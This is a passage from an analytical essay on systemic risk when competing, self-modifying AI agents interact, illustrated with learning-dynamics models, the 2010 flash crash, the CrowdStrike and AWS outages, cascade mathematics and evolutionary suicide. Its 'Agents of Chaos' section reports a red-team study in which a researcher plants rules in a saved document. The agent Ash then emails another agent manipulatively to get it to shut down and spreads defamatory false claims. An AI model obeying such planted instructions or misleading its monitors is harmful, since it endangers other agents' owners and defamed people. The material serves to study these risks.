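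More players make settling harder. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to $n$ players. When payoffs are uncorrelated, learning settles on a unique outcome only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e(n-1)}$$

where $e$ is the mathematical constant 2.718. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. Two players with exactly opposed interests settle if they forget at all, but three or more must forget fast enough. As the number of players grows without limit, the stable region vanishes for games in which interests conflict.

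That result was mostly derived mathematically, for games with infinitely many moves. The researchers simulated games with at most five players, because the table of payoffs becomes enormous, and could give each of the five only four moves. The predicted boundary was less accurate there than for two players with 50 moves. But limiting players to a few moves may not make a game with many players safe. Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, gave each of many players only two moves and found that learning still often fails to settle.

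Real payoffs are not random, and competing companies do not all learn in the same way. Many markets also have features that help agents settle, such as when each firm has a product that clearly suits it best. The models therefore cannot quantify the risk in any actual market, but they undermine the usual assumption that agents that keep learning will eventually reach an equilibrium, especially when there are many agents.

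### Why chaos is not collapse

A chaotic market can still serve its customers. In Galla and Farmer's games, the players' earnings fluctuate irregularly, but the games contain nothing that can fail. Whether swings cause a system to fail depends on how large they are and how much reserve the system has to absorb them.

Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, describe a model in which many agents repeatedly choose between two resources and each resource gets worse as more agents use it. Take two equally good servers. If a share $x$ of the agents uses the first server today, tomorrow's share is

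$$x' = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{g(x - 1/2)}}$$

The number $g$ increases with the population size and the agents' learning rate. The agents settle on an even split if $g$ is at most 8. At $g = 11$, the first server's share of the traffic alternates daily between about 90% and 10% forever. Metaxas and Sapsis note that in models of this type, the long-run average converges to the equilibrium even when the daily shares are chaotic.

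Each server therefore carries 50% of the traffic on average, and a monthly report would show nothing wrong. The cycle is harmless if each server can handle 95% of the traffic, but if each can handle only 60%, one of them is overloaded every day. Stable averages are a good reply to the claim that unsettled learning must end badly, but they are reassuring only when the system can withstand the swings around the average.

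A calm system may also be vulnerable to large shocks. Metaxas and Sapsis extend the model to agents that remember the risk of a rare disruption, such as an accident on one of two roads. For some settings, the equilibrium survives small disturbances, but cycles or chaos persist if the system starts far enough from it. A large shock could therefore cause lasting swings in a market that had been steady for months. Like the earlier results on learning, this one is theoretical.

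### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems destabilizing one another occurred in the US stock market. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and analyzes every trade in the market where the crash began.

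That market was the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Trading was already volatile that day when, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its algorithm was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster when other traders traded more.

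High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They hold positions only briefly, so they soon began selling too. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The algorithm treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, although the fast traders had absorbed almost none. Under the 9% rule, it would respond to 27,000 traded contracts by selling about 2,400 more in the next minute.

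Meanwhile, offers to buy were disappearing. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), an SEC official's speech about the investigation, reported that standing offers to buy covered about 100,000 contracts that morning, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 by 2:40. Within about four more minutes, only about 1,000 were left. Offers close to the current price had remained steady for most of the day, so traders who watched only those would have missed the decline.

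At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to rise. But a second crisis was starting in individual shares, with over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities taking place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares briefly sold for a penny or less. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

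### What the fast traders caused and what they amplified

High-frequency traders did not start the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 of them from their trading on the previous three days and found that they responded to price changes the same way during the crash as before it. Over a few seconds, they tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell. This does little harm on a calm day, but it adds to the selling in a falling market. Shortly before the pause, they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts while prices fell further. In the abstract of a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

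The fast traders also could not have stopped the fall, because together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts and the fund company wanted to sell 75,000. Whether fast traders can steady a market depends more on how much they are willing to hold than on how much they trade, though people who expect them to steady it tend to look at trading volume.

The large order alone doesn't explain the crash either. Berman notes that the algorithm sold about half of its contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering. The same order might have passed unnoticed in a market with more buyers. Researchers still disagree about the details. Kirilenko and colleagues cite Menkveld and Yueshen's argument that the usual trading link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down, and another study that found that signs of dangerous trading had appeared hours earlier.

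The crisis in individual shares had a different cause. Many trading firms told investigators that they had stopped trading or cut back because prices were moving too fast, they had hit their own risk limits, or they suspected that their data was wrong. Each decision was prudent, but together they removed the buyers. Even after Procter & Gamble's shares had fallen 23%, too few people bought them to stop the fall from reaching 36%, although Berman estimates that $25 million of purchases would have been enough.

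The flash crash is evidence from a comparable system. Its trading programs reacted quickly but followed fixed rules, and nobody has suggested that they rewrote those rules that afternoon. Self-modifying traders would add a slower cycle, in which each used what it learned from one crash to change how it behaved in the next. They might learn to buy when prices fall too far, or to sell earlier than everyone else. Selling early would work well for the first agent to try it, but badly once the rest had learned to do the same.

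Language models may not learn by the rule in Galla and Farmer's games, and their behaviour changed with their instructions in Hansen and Lee's herding experiment. The Cournot market suggests a way to test trading or pricing agents directly. Researchers could let a group of agents settle, shift all their offers in the same direction, and measure whether the deviation shrinks or grows each round. Repeating the test with more agents or more frequent updates would show how close the group was to instability. Testing one agent against a fixed market would not show this, because the market would not respond to the agent.

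### Limiting how fast agents adjust

A speed limit can be too strict. In the Cournot market, a deviation shared by all the firms vanishes in a single round if the adjustment speed is exactly $2/(n+1)$, or 0.4 for four firms. At a tenth of that speed, the firms need 22 rounds to remove 90% of it. If a real shock changes what customers need, agents that adjust this slowly will keep offering the wrong amount for weeks. Fast agents can also correct errors that slow ones leave in place, and the E-mini's quick recovery depended on somebody buying quickly.

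The right limit also depends on who else is in the market. If the firms adjust at different speeds $a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n$, the linear market settles only if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{a_i}{4 - a_i} < 1$$

The firms in effect share an allowance of 1. A firm that adjusts fully uses a third of it, and a firm at half speed uses a seventh. If only one of the four firms slows to half speed, the other three still use the whole allowance and the market stays unstable. If two slow down, the total is about 0.95 and the market settles. One firm therefore cannot stabilize the market on its own, and a firm racing to release updates has little reason to try. A fixed limit on each agent will also fail eventually if the number of agents keeps growing.

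Requiring agents to take turns may be less burdensome than slowing them all down, as the example of the four firms suggests. But it needs a coordinator, such as an exchange or a cloud provider, to assign each agent a time for its updates. Each agent would also have to see the others' latest behaviour before its turn.

Trading halts intervene later, after prices have already moved too far. During the five-second pause in the E-mini, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade, and an auction then set the opening price. The CFTC and SEC concluded that a pause gives people time to reassess their strategies and allows algorithms to reset their parameters. It is hard to know how much the pause helped, because we can't observe what would have happened without it.

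A pause does not by itself change the rules that agents follow. If the four sellers of computing time stopped for a day and resumed with the same agents and the same data, the swings would continue. The E-mini pause could help because it gave new buyers time to arrive. A pause in one market may also leave the problem unsolved in another. On 24 August 2015, E-mini trading stopped from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. after the price fell by its 5% limit. The main fund tracking the same index still opened 5.2% down, according to an SEC report reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

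Uncoordinated pauses can make matters worse. In 2010 many trading firms had automatic pauses that began at different times and removed buyers from a market that was still open. The SEC responded with a trial rule that stopped trading in a share for everyone if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The rule took effect for about a dozen shares over the next few months. Berman supported a more flexible version that would keep prices within a band, but acknowledged that it would treat the symptom and not necessarily the cause.

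For self-modifying agents, an equivalent measure would be to freeze updates while the agents keep working. The freeze would have to begin for all of them at once, and quickly enough to contain any failure already spreading between them. The operator would also need a safe version to return to. If the operator froze the four sellers on a day when they were all offering nothing, the market would stay empty unless the operator restored the offers they made before the swings began.

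## How shared infrastructure spreads a failure

How soon a freeze on updates must begin depends on how a failure spreads. One company's failure can spread to another through the models, cloud services and software packages that rival agents share, and through the message channels they read.

### Three routes

A failure spreads most directly through a faulty shared component, such as a bad model version that reaches every agent calling it at about the same time.

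Agents can also pass a failure to each other. An agent that has stored a false price may publish it where others look for prices, and one that has received a malicious instruction may forward it. Self-modification makes the damage harder to undo, because agents that read either may save it and act on it weeks later, after somebody has repaired the sender.

On the third route, work moves from failed agents to the survivors. Suppose $N$ firms share the work equally and each uses a fraction $u$ of its capacity. If $k$ of them fail, each survivor has to run at

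$$\frac{uN}{N-k}$$

Ten delivery firms that each use 85% of their capacity can absorb the loss of one, since the other nine then run at 94%. Losing two would push the remaining eight to 106%. If the firms start at 92%, a single failure overloads all the others.

### How many failures follow from one

Let $R$ be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. The first failure causes $R$ more, those cause $R^2$, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

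$$1 + R + R^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

The sum is 2 when $R$ is 0.5, 10 when $R$ is 0.9 and 100 when $R$ is 0.99. When $R$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the failure can keep spreading until no agents are left to fail or somebody stops it.

$R$ is the rate at which a failed agent causes other failures, multiplied by the time until someone contains it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a failed agent causes 0.02 failures a minute and that engineers take 30 minutes to isolate it. $R$ is then 0.6, and the expected total is 2.5 failures, including the first. If the agents start exchanging messages and updates more often, and this raises the rate to 0.05, $R$ becomes 1.5. A single failure can now spread through the whole fleet, even though the agents are no more likely to break down on their own and the engineers are no slower. To bring $R$ back below 1, the engineers would have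 to isolate each failed agent in less than 20 minutes. Competition that speeds up the agents but not the engineers can therefore push $R$ above 1 without anyone noticing a change in the agents' quality.

Nagaraj and Lee calculate how far such an outbreak spreads in a very large fleet. In their model each agent has connections to $c$ others on average, chosen at random, and a failure crosses each connection with probability $q$, so $R = cq$. An agent escapes only if none of its connections brings the failure from an agent in the outbreak. The share of the fleet in a large outbreak, $S$, therefore solves

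$$S = 1 - e^{-RS}$$

| $R$ | Share of the fleet in a large outbreak |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

$S$ is also the chance that one random failure starts a large outbreak. At an $R$ of 1.5, 42% of initial failures die out because the failed agent, or the few it affects, happens to pass nothing on. Two failures in a row would die out 17% of the time, so an operator who has seen two small incidents can't conclude that the fleet is below the threshold.

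A faulty component can start many outbreaks at once. If a dangerous instruction reaches 1% of a large fleet directly and $R$ is 0.9, Nagaraj and Lee's formula for many starting points implies that about 7% of the fleet would eventually be exposed. This estimate is theoretical, and nobody has measured $R$ for deployed agents. The formula also assumes random connections, which poorly describe a fleet in which thousands of agents depend on one cloud provider.

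### Networks that depend on each other

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the outbreak grows gradually as $R$ rises past 1, reaching only about 2% of the fleet at $R = 1.01$. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009) that systems that depend on each other can collapse much more abruptly.

A companion paper with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), uses the example of power stations and the computer servers that control them. When a station fails, the servers it powers stop, and the other stations that depend on those servers then shut down too. In the example, one failed station leads to a blackout across more than half of the system. AI agents could be in a similar position if they ran on a cloud provider's servers and the provider used them to keep those servers running.

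The simplest model has two networks, and each node (a station or a server) needs one partner in the other network. Let $p$ be the share of nodes in the first network that survive an initial shock, and let $k$ be the average number of connections a node has within its own network. A node still works at the end if it survived the shock, has a connection to the main working cluster in its own network, and has a partner with a connection to the main working cluster in the other. If the connections are random, each of the last two conditions holds with probability $1 - e^{-kP}$, where $P$ is the share of nodes that work at the end. So

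$$P = p\left(1 - e^{-kP}\right)^2$$

A single network has no partners to lose, and the bracket appears only once. With four connections per node, the two formulas give:

| Nodes that survive the first shock | Working at the end, single network | Working at the end, interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

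Between the third and fourth rows, the initial damage grows by one percentage point and the share of the interdependent networks still working falls from 37% to zero. Each loss in one network removes support from the other, so failures pass back and forth between them. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) likewise contrasts the continuous breakdown of isolated networks with the abrupt collapse of interdependent ones.

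Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the few nodes with very many connections, make interdependent networks more vulnerable to random failures. In a single network, hubs improve resilience because a random failure will usually miss them. In interdependent networks, a hub may depend on a node in another network that has very few connections, and the hub stops working when that node fails.

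The collapse is so sharp partly because every node in the model needs exactly one partner and has no substitute for it. A real company may have a spare server or a person who can take over. *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites a paper by Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin in which, according to its title, reducing the coupling between networks turns the abrupt transition into a continuous one. Even a partial backup may therefore make failures more gradual as well as less frequent.

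### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A clear recent example of a faulty component reaching its users is the update that CrowdStrike, whose security software watches customers' computers for intruders, sent out on 19 July 2024. The update, released at 04:09 UTC, was a configuration file meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, the file had put more than 8 million Windows systems into a restart loop, which works out to over 100,000 a minute on average.

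CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a detection feature, introduced in February, that was defined with 21 inputs although the software supplied only 20. The company's tests and the four sets of detection rules it released in March and April did not expose the mismatch, because they accepted any value for the 21st input and the software therefore never read it. In July, CrowdStrike added a rule that required a specific value for that input. The company's automatic checker approved the file because it also assumed that the software would supply 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the software tried to read the missing input, read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

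No computer passed the fault to another, so $R$ was zero. This was purely a common-cause failure, so isolating the crashed machines would not have protected any others. Macs, Linux machines and computers that were offline during the 78 minutes were unaffected.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that came online later but did not fix those that had already crashed. Over 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was essentially complete after roughly ten days.

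CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Its configuration files, which were meant for responding quickly to new threats, did not go through these stages. Attackers and defenders are rivals who keep adapting to each other, which gives a security company a reason to hurry. AI agents played no part in the failure. CrowdStrike's software does contain AI models, but the faulty file was separate from them.

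### The AWS outage of October 2025

A database failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, shows how problems can continue after engineers have repaired the first fault. Many other AWS services use the database, which is called DynamoDB. InfoQ (2025), summarising the company's analysis, attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the automated system that managed DynamoDB's entries in the DNS, the directory that turns names into network addresses. Programs could no longer find the database, and other services that relied on it then failed, including the one that starts new virtual servers.

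The disruption lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The database's own errors stopped at 2:40 a.m., so about 80% of the 14.5 hours came after it had recovered. From 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m., some of the systems that distribute traffic among servers had connection errors. Converge Digest counted over 75 affected services and noted that some were still working through backlogs after AWS had declared all of them recovered. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

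AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier failure of the same database that also disrupted other AWS services. A company that estimates its risk from the time it takes to repair one component will underestimate how long its customers may be without service.

The AWS outage didn't involve competing AI agents either. Both cases come from comparable systems, and they show that a small defect in a shared component can stop many users within minutes. They don't show how often self-modifying agents would introduce such defects.

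### Agents that pass on instructions

Messages can spread a failure between agents that share no software. Nagaraj and Lee add this route to their model by supposing that each agent can send text to $c'$ others, and that each recipient does what a compromised sender asks with probability $p$. The combined spread is then

$$R = cq + c'p$$

In the paper's example, the technical connections contribute 0.8 and the messages 0.4. Either would be safe alone because it is below 1, but together they come to 1.2, enough for an outbreak to reach 31% of the fleet. An audit of only the technical connections would have rated the fleet safe. The two numbers can be added only if an agent that has been persuaded to do something harmful then spreads the failure by both routes. If it can spread only the persuasive message, an outbreak requires at least one route to exceed 1 by itself, so this fleet would be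 safe.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six real agents that could write to one another. The agents had email accounts, a chat service, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead them. The agents were self-modifying, since they could edit their own operating instructions, but they were not competing.

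One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added special days with their own rules, including one on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded it of the day, Ash sent a manipulative email to another agent, Flux. Ash also gave a third agent the link to the constitution, unprompted. The paper does not report that these attempts to spread a failure shut down any other agent.

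False information spread further in a test after the two weeks. A researcher pretending to be Ash's owner described an invented emergency and made defamatory claims about a named person. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes other researchers were asking about the message. In another test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also set up a background task to check for new messages indefinitely.

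Some agents resisted manipulation. A researcher tried to make one broadcast a disguised message telling other agents to send out their identifiers and spread a false alarm, but the agent decoded the message and refused. Doug and Mira, the two agents running on Claude, improved each other's security. Both received the same request to move a file, and Mira complied while Doug refused. After they posted summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like manipulation, and Mira adopted the stricter policy. Doug had also taught Mira how to download research papers. The agents shared useful skills and warnings through the same kind of channel that spread Ash's harmful instructions.

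Agreement between Doug and Mira was not always good evidence. When a researcher claimed that someone had stolen the owner's chat account, they rejected the claim after using that same account to confirm the owner's identity. Each then treated the other's conclusion as support, although both had relied on the account in question.

The study shows that such failures are possible, but it cannot be used to estimate $R$. It had only six agents, and the researchers chose their attacks freely and did not record every failed attempt. People also started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often did not run. Larger studies are scarce. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) relies on invented scenarios about power grids and social welfare, and describes research on these risks as just beginning.

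METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face the month before, during a security evaluation. These agents were near-copies of one another, not rivals.

### Staged release and common repair

A staged release helps more when each stage is more likely to reveal a fault. Suppose an update goes first to 1% of agents, then to 10% and finally to all of them, and each of the first two stages has an 80% chance of revealing a fault. A faulty update will then reach 6.4% of the agents on average. If each stage has only a 20% chance of revealing it, the average rises to 66%.

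CrowdStrike's experience fits both cases. The July file crashed computers almost as soon as they used it, so a trial on a few thousand machines would probably have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike has since introduced such trials. But the miscount behind the crash had already gone through a staged release in February, and more stages would not have revealed it because nothing used the 21st input then.

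Staging also has drawbacks. If the update fixes a security hole, the agents updated last remain exposed to attackers while they wait. A company afraid of losing customers to a rival will want to shorten the stages. Each customer would prefer to let others update first, but if they all wait a month, they will all discover the fault a month later. Staging is harder still for self-modifying agents, because the first 1% to update may have changed their tools and memories so much that a successful trial on them is weak evidence that the update is safe for the rest.

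When a trial reveals a fault, the operator can return to the previous version. Restoring software is much easier than undoing its effects, as the ten days after CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update showed. With self-modifying agents, the operator also has to know when the trouble began. If Ash's owner had restored its memory from a copy made after it saved the link, the link would have come back. Restoring an earlier copy would still not have removed the link from the other agent.

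Shared infrastructure also makes repair faster. CrowdStrike's engineers had to withdraw one file, and every customer who came online afterwards was safe. Suppose instead that ten companies each maintain their own software with the same defect, and each takes a random time, averaging ten days, to find and fix it. If these times are independent and exponentially distributed, meaning the chance of finishing on any given day never changes, the last company will take 29 days on average. Security companies can also use what they learn from an attack on one customer to protect the others. Moving everyone onto separate systems would give up these benefits, so it makes most sense where a common fault would do more damage than many slow repairs.

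### Separation and backup providers

Separation limits how far a failure can spread. If an operator divides a fleet into $m$ equal groups with no connections between them, an outbreak from one failed agent in Nagaraj and Lee's model can reach at most a share $S/m$ of the fleet. With $R = 1.5$ and ten groups, that limit is 5.8%, compared with 58% for an undivided fleet.

The limit applies only to an outbreak with one starting point. An attacker who compromises an agent in every group still reaches the full 58% of the fleet, and a faulty model that all the groups use can reach all of them without crossing any boundary. The limit also requires the groups to stop exchanging messages. If messages alone have an $R$ of 1.5, a large outbreak reaches at least 58% of the fleet no matter how many technical barriers the operator builds. But a complete ban on messages would have prevented Doug from warning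 Mira. A channel that lets agents send warnings but not instructions would be a reasonable compromise, though a language model may struggle to tell the two apart.

Cloud providers already separate their data centres into regions. Converge Digest lists only the Northern Virginia region as affected in the AWS outage, but InfoQ reports that it was AWS's most popular region. Dividing systems into ten groups offers much less protection if most of the important work is in one of them.

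A backup provider needs enough spare capacity as well as different weaknesses. Suppose three providers each have a third of the customers and run at 70% of capacity. If one fails and its customers move to the other two, those two would have to run at 105%, and the backup plan would spread the outage. If all three had been running at 60%, the remaining two could take everyone. A backup contract makes a customer fairly safe when few others have one, but it protects less when thousands do. Customers could test for this by asking the provider what it would do if everyone switched on the same morning.

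### Whether monitoring can prevent irreversible harm

Engineers can also lower $R$ by finding failures sooner. Nagaraj and Lee give a formula for how long a monitor takes to recognise that an agent has gone wrong. If it checks every $\Delta$ minutes, the expected delay is

$$\frac{\Delta}{2} + \frac{\Delta \ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

$D$ measures how much evidence each check provides, and $\alpha$ is the tolerance for false alarms. In one of their examples, $D = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, so the monitor needs about 35 checks. If it checks once a minute and a failed agent causes 0.05 failures a minute, $R$ is about 1.75 even if engineers isolate the agent immediately after detection. Checking every 30 seconds would lower $R$ to about 0.88, provided each check still brings as much new evidence. Extra monitors are less useful if they all read the same log, because falsifying it would mislead them all.

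Nagaraj and Lee nevertheless go further than their theorem about catching errors afterwards. They claim that even monitoring agents as they run cannot reduce the chance of an irreversible event, such as the deletion of a production database. They write the chance of at least one such event in a period $T$ as

$$1 - e^{-\Lambda T}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the rate at which the event occurs. In this second theorem the chance is the same for every monitoring policy, and only prevention, such as removing the agent's permission to delete, lowers it.

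The conclusion follows almost directly from Nagaraj and Lee's assumptions that the event is instantaneous and that nothing a monitor does while the agent is running can change $\Lambda$. Their simulation confirms the result, but it could not have shown anything else because it draws the time of the catastrophe independently of the monitor.

Whether the theorem's assumptions hold depends on whether there is a warning. Suppose a healthy agent never deletes the database, but a compromised one has a 1% chance of doing so each hour. Over 100 hours, the chance of a deletion is 63%. If a monitor notices the compromise after one hour and cuts off the agent's access, the chance falls to 1%. A deletion would still be sudden and irreversible, but the monitor has changed $\Lambda$, which the theorem assumes doesn't happen. Ash, for instance, stored the link to its constitution before the researcher used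 the link to cause trouble, so somebody checking its memory could have removed the link in time.

Nagaraj and Lee reply that a halt can work only if it comes before the event, and that an instantaneous event leaves no time to react. This is right when the event is the first sign of trouble. They accept that the risk becomes partly controllable if the action takes time, but they classify a compulsory delay as prevention, not monitoring. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a ten-minute delay before a deletion achieves little unless somebody is watching during it.

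The theorem also assumes that the catastrophe happens at a single time, whereas a failure that spreads from agent to agent gives warning. The first deleted database is lost, but its loss can alert the owners of agents that the failure has not yet reached. Monitoring then prevents irreversible harm to those owners by keeping $R$ below 1. It cannot do this when a faulty component makes every agent delete its database in the same second.

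For harm of that kind, Nagaraj and Lee's advice is sound. A trading firm can set a maximum order size that its agents cannot exceed, and a software company can let its coding agents read the production database but not change it. However, these limits also block useful work. An agent that cannot change the database cannot repair it overnight, while a rival company's agent may be able to repair that company's database.

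## How gradual erosion can end in sudden collapse

Limits and spare capacity cost money every day but are useful only in an emergency. A company that competes on speed or price therefore has a reason to cut both, and nothing may go wrong for a long time.

### A stock that looks healthy

Take ten users who share a fish stock (with invented numbers). The stock $x$ cannot exceed 100. It grows slowly when it is small, because few fish are breeding, and slowly when it is nearly full, because the fish run out of room. If each user takes $h$ per unit of time, the stock changes at the rate

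$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\left(1 - \frac{x}{100}\right) - 10h$$

The stock grows fastest when it is at 50, where growth reaches 25. If each user takes 2.4, the total take is 24 and the stock holds at 60. It returns to 60 after a small loss, but if something pushes it below 40, growth can no longer cover the take and the stock falls to zero. If each user takes 2.6, the total of 26 exceeds the maximum growth, so the stock falls from any level. Starting at 60, it takes about 16 time units to fall to 40 and only 6 more to reach zero.

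| Each user's take | Total take | Stable stock | Sudden loss that would push the stock to its tipping point | Time for a small disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 16 | 80 | 60 | 1.2 |
| 2.1 | 21 | 70 | 40 | 1.7 |
| 2.4 | 24 | 60 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 2.49 | 24.9 | 53 | 6 | 11 |
| 2.6 | 26 | none | none needed | never |

The total take rises with each row of the table, so anyone who tracked only that total would see steady improvement. Even at 2.6, every user gets the full amount until the last fish is gone.

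No single user does much harm. If one of the ten raises its catch by 8%, from 2.4 to 2.6, the stable stock falls by about one unit. Five users can do this and the stock can still just hold at 50. A sixth increase of the same size leaves no stable level. The stock then declines very slowly at first, taking about 51 time units to fall from 60 to 40, and then 7 to fall from 40 to zero.

Going back to the old catch of 2.4 each saves the stock only if the users do so while the stock is above 40. At 30, they would have to take less than 2.1 each, and at 20, less than 1.6.

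### What agents could use up

For AI agents, the resource might be people's time to review updates, spare computing capacity or public trust, though none of these behaves exactly like a fish stock.

Suppose reviewers can check an average of 25 updates a week. If updates arrive at random and the time each one needs varies randomly, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait, including the review itself, as $1/(25-\lambda)$ weeks, where $\lambda$ is the average number of updates arriving each week. The wait is a fifth of a week at 20 updates, one week at 24 and ten weeks at 24.9. Above 25, the backlog grows steadily, but it clears once arrivals fall below that rate. A review queue collapses only if the overload also reduces the reviewers' capacity, for example because they approve updates without reading them and then have to deal with the faults.

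Computing capacity is even less like a fish stock, since a server that was busy on Monday is free again on Tuesday. Companies can also buy more servers and hire more reviewers. Trust may be the closest match, because people who have lost most of their trust in a system may be slow to give it another chance, but nobody has measured how fast trust regrows.

With a constant take, the decline speeds up only if using up the reserve slows its replacement. If the fish stock gained 25 per time unit whatever its size, a take of 26 would reduce it steadily from 60 to zero over 60 time units.

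### When selection destroys the population

Selection can push a population past such a threshold without anyone choosing it. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* (Gyllenberg and Parvinen, 2001) defines evolutionary suicide as a process in which a viable population adapts in a way that leaves it unable to persist.

Matsuda and Abrams found the earliest example in 1994, according to Vitale and Kisdi (2018), in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*. Their prey animals gain food by foraging but expose themselves to predators. An animal that forages a little less is safer, so cautious animals spread. Predators then catch less, and more of them are searching at any moment, which makes foraging riskier still and favours even more caution. Meanwhile the population shrinks because everyone eats less. With the values that Matsuda and Abrams used for the prey, its size $n$ changes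 at the rate

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = n\left[\frac{c}{1+c} - 0.1 - 0.25n - \frac{cP}{1+cn}\right]$$

Here $c$ is the foraging effort and $P$ the density of predators. The first term in the brackets is births, and the last is deaths from predators, which fall as $n$ rises because more predators are busy eating. If $P = 0.5$, the population settles at 1.85 when the effort is 4, at 1.52 when it is 3 and at 1.23 when it is 2.5. When the effort falls just below 2.33, the population drops from about 0.98 to zero. At each of these levels of effort, an animal that forages slightly less than the others still does better.

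In this model, collapse comes from too little activity, and Vitale and Kisdi prove that rising effort cannot cause it. Similarly, the prudent trading firms that withdrew during the flash crash made trading more dangerous for the firms that stayed. The model requires the number of predators to stay roughly constant. If the predators eat only this prey, they starve as it becomes scarce, and this kind of extinction can't happen.

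Selection for greedier harvesting can have the same result. *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) models consumers whose harvesting intensity evolves. More intense harvesting always benefits the individual, so it always spreads. In one version, the equations imply that the resource settles at 67% of its unharvested level when the intensity is 3, and at 29% when it is 4.28. Any higher intensity destroys both the resource and the consumers.

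Selection can drive a population extinct only if the population collapses abruptly. If it shrank smoothly to zero as its members became greedier, the last few would live in an almost empty environment. An even greedier variant could not spread there, because it would do no better than it would alone, and alone it would die out. Before an abrupt collapse, however, enough of the resource remains for the greedier variant to thrive at first.

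A second condition concerns how competitors affect one another. When a single number, such as the amount of food left, captures everything in the environment that matters to them, selection cannot destroy the population while its size is steady. Parvinen and Dieckmann found that selection can still destroy it through growing swings in size. In a version of the model without direct competition between consumers, the population is steady at an intensity of 0.15, fluctuates at 0.2234, and dies out at 0.2240, only 0.3% higher.

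No one knows how often this happens in nature, because fossils rarely show why a species disappeared. Parvinen and Dieckmann list many models but cite only one experimental paper. They also describe several things that can prevent such extinctions, including populations that live in separate places and harmful traits that hurt the individuals that have them more as the traits get stronger. People, unlike animals, can also agree on rules and enforce them.

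### Bacteria that poison themselves

Bacterial populations have collapsed in a similar way in experiments. *Ecological suicide in microbes* (Ratzke, Denk and Gore, 2018) describes bacteria that alter their surroundings until they can no longer survive there. The researchers grew the soil bacterium *Paenibacillus* with glucose in a weakly buffered medium, according to *When toxins preserve populations*, an account from Denk's university, LMU Munich. A buffer is a chemical that resists changes in acidity, so in a weakly buffered medium the bacteria's waste can change the acidity a great deal.

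Denser populations changed the acidity more and were more likely to die out. Helping the bacteria grow could therefore kill them, and antibiotics could save them by slowing their growth. Ratzke and colleagues also saw populations of a single species rise and fall repeatedly, and found ecological suicide in a wide variety of microbes.

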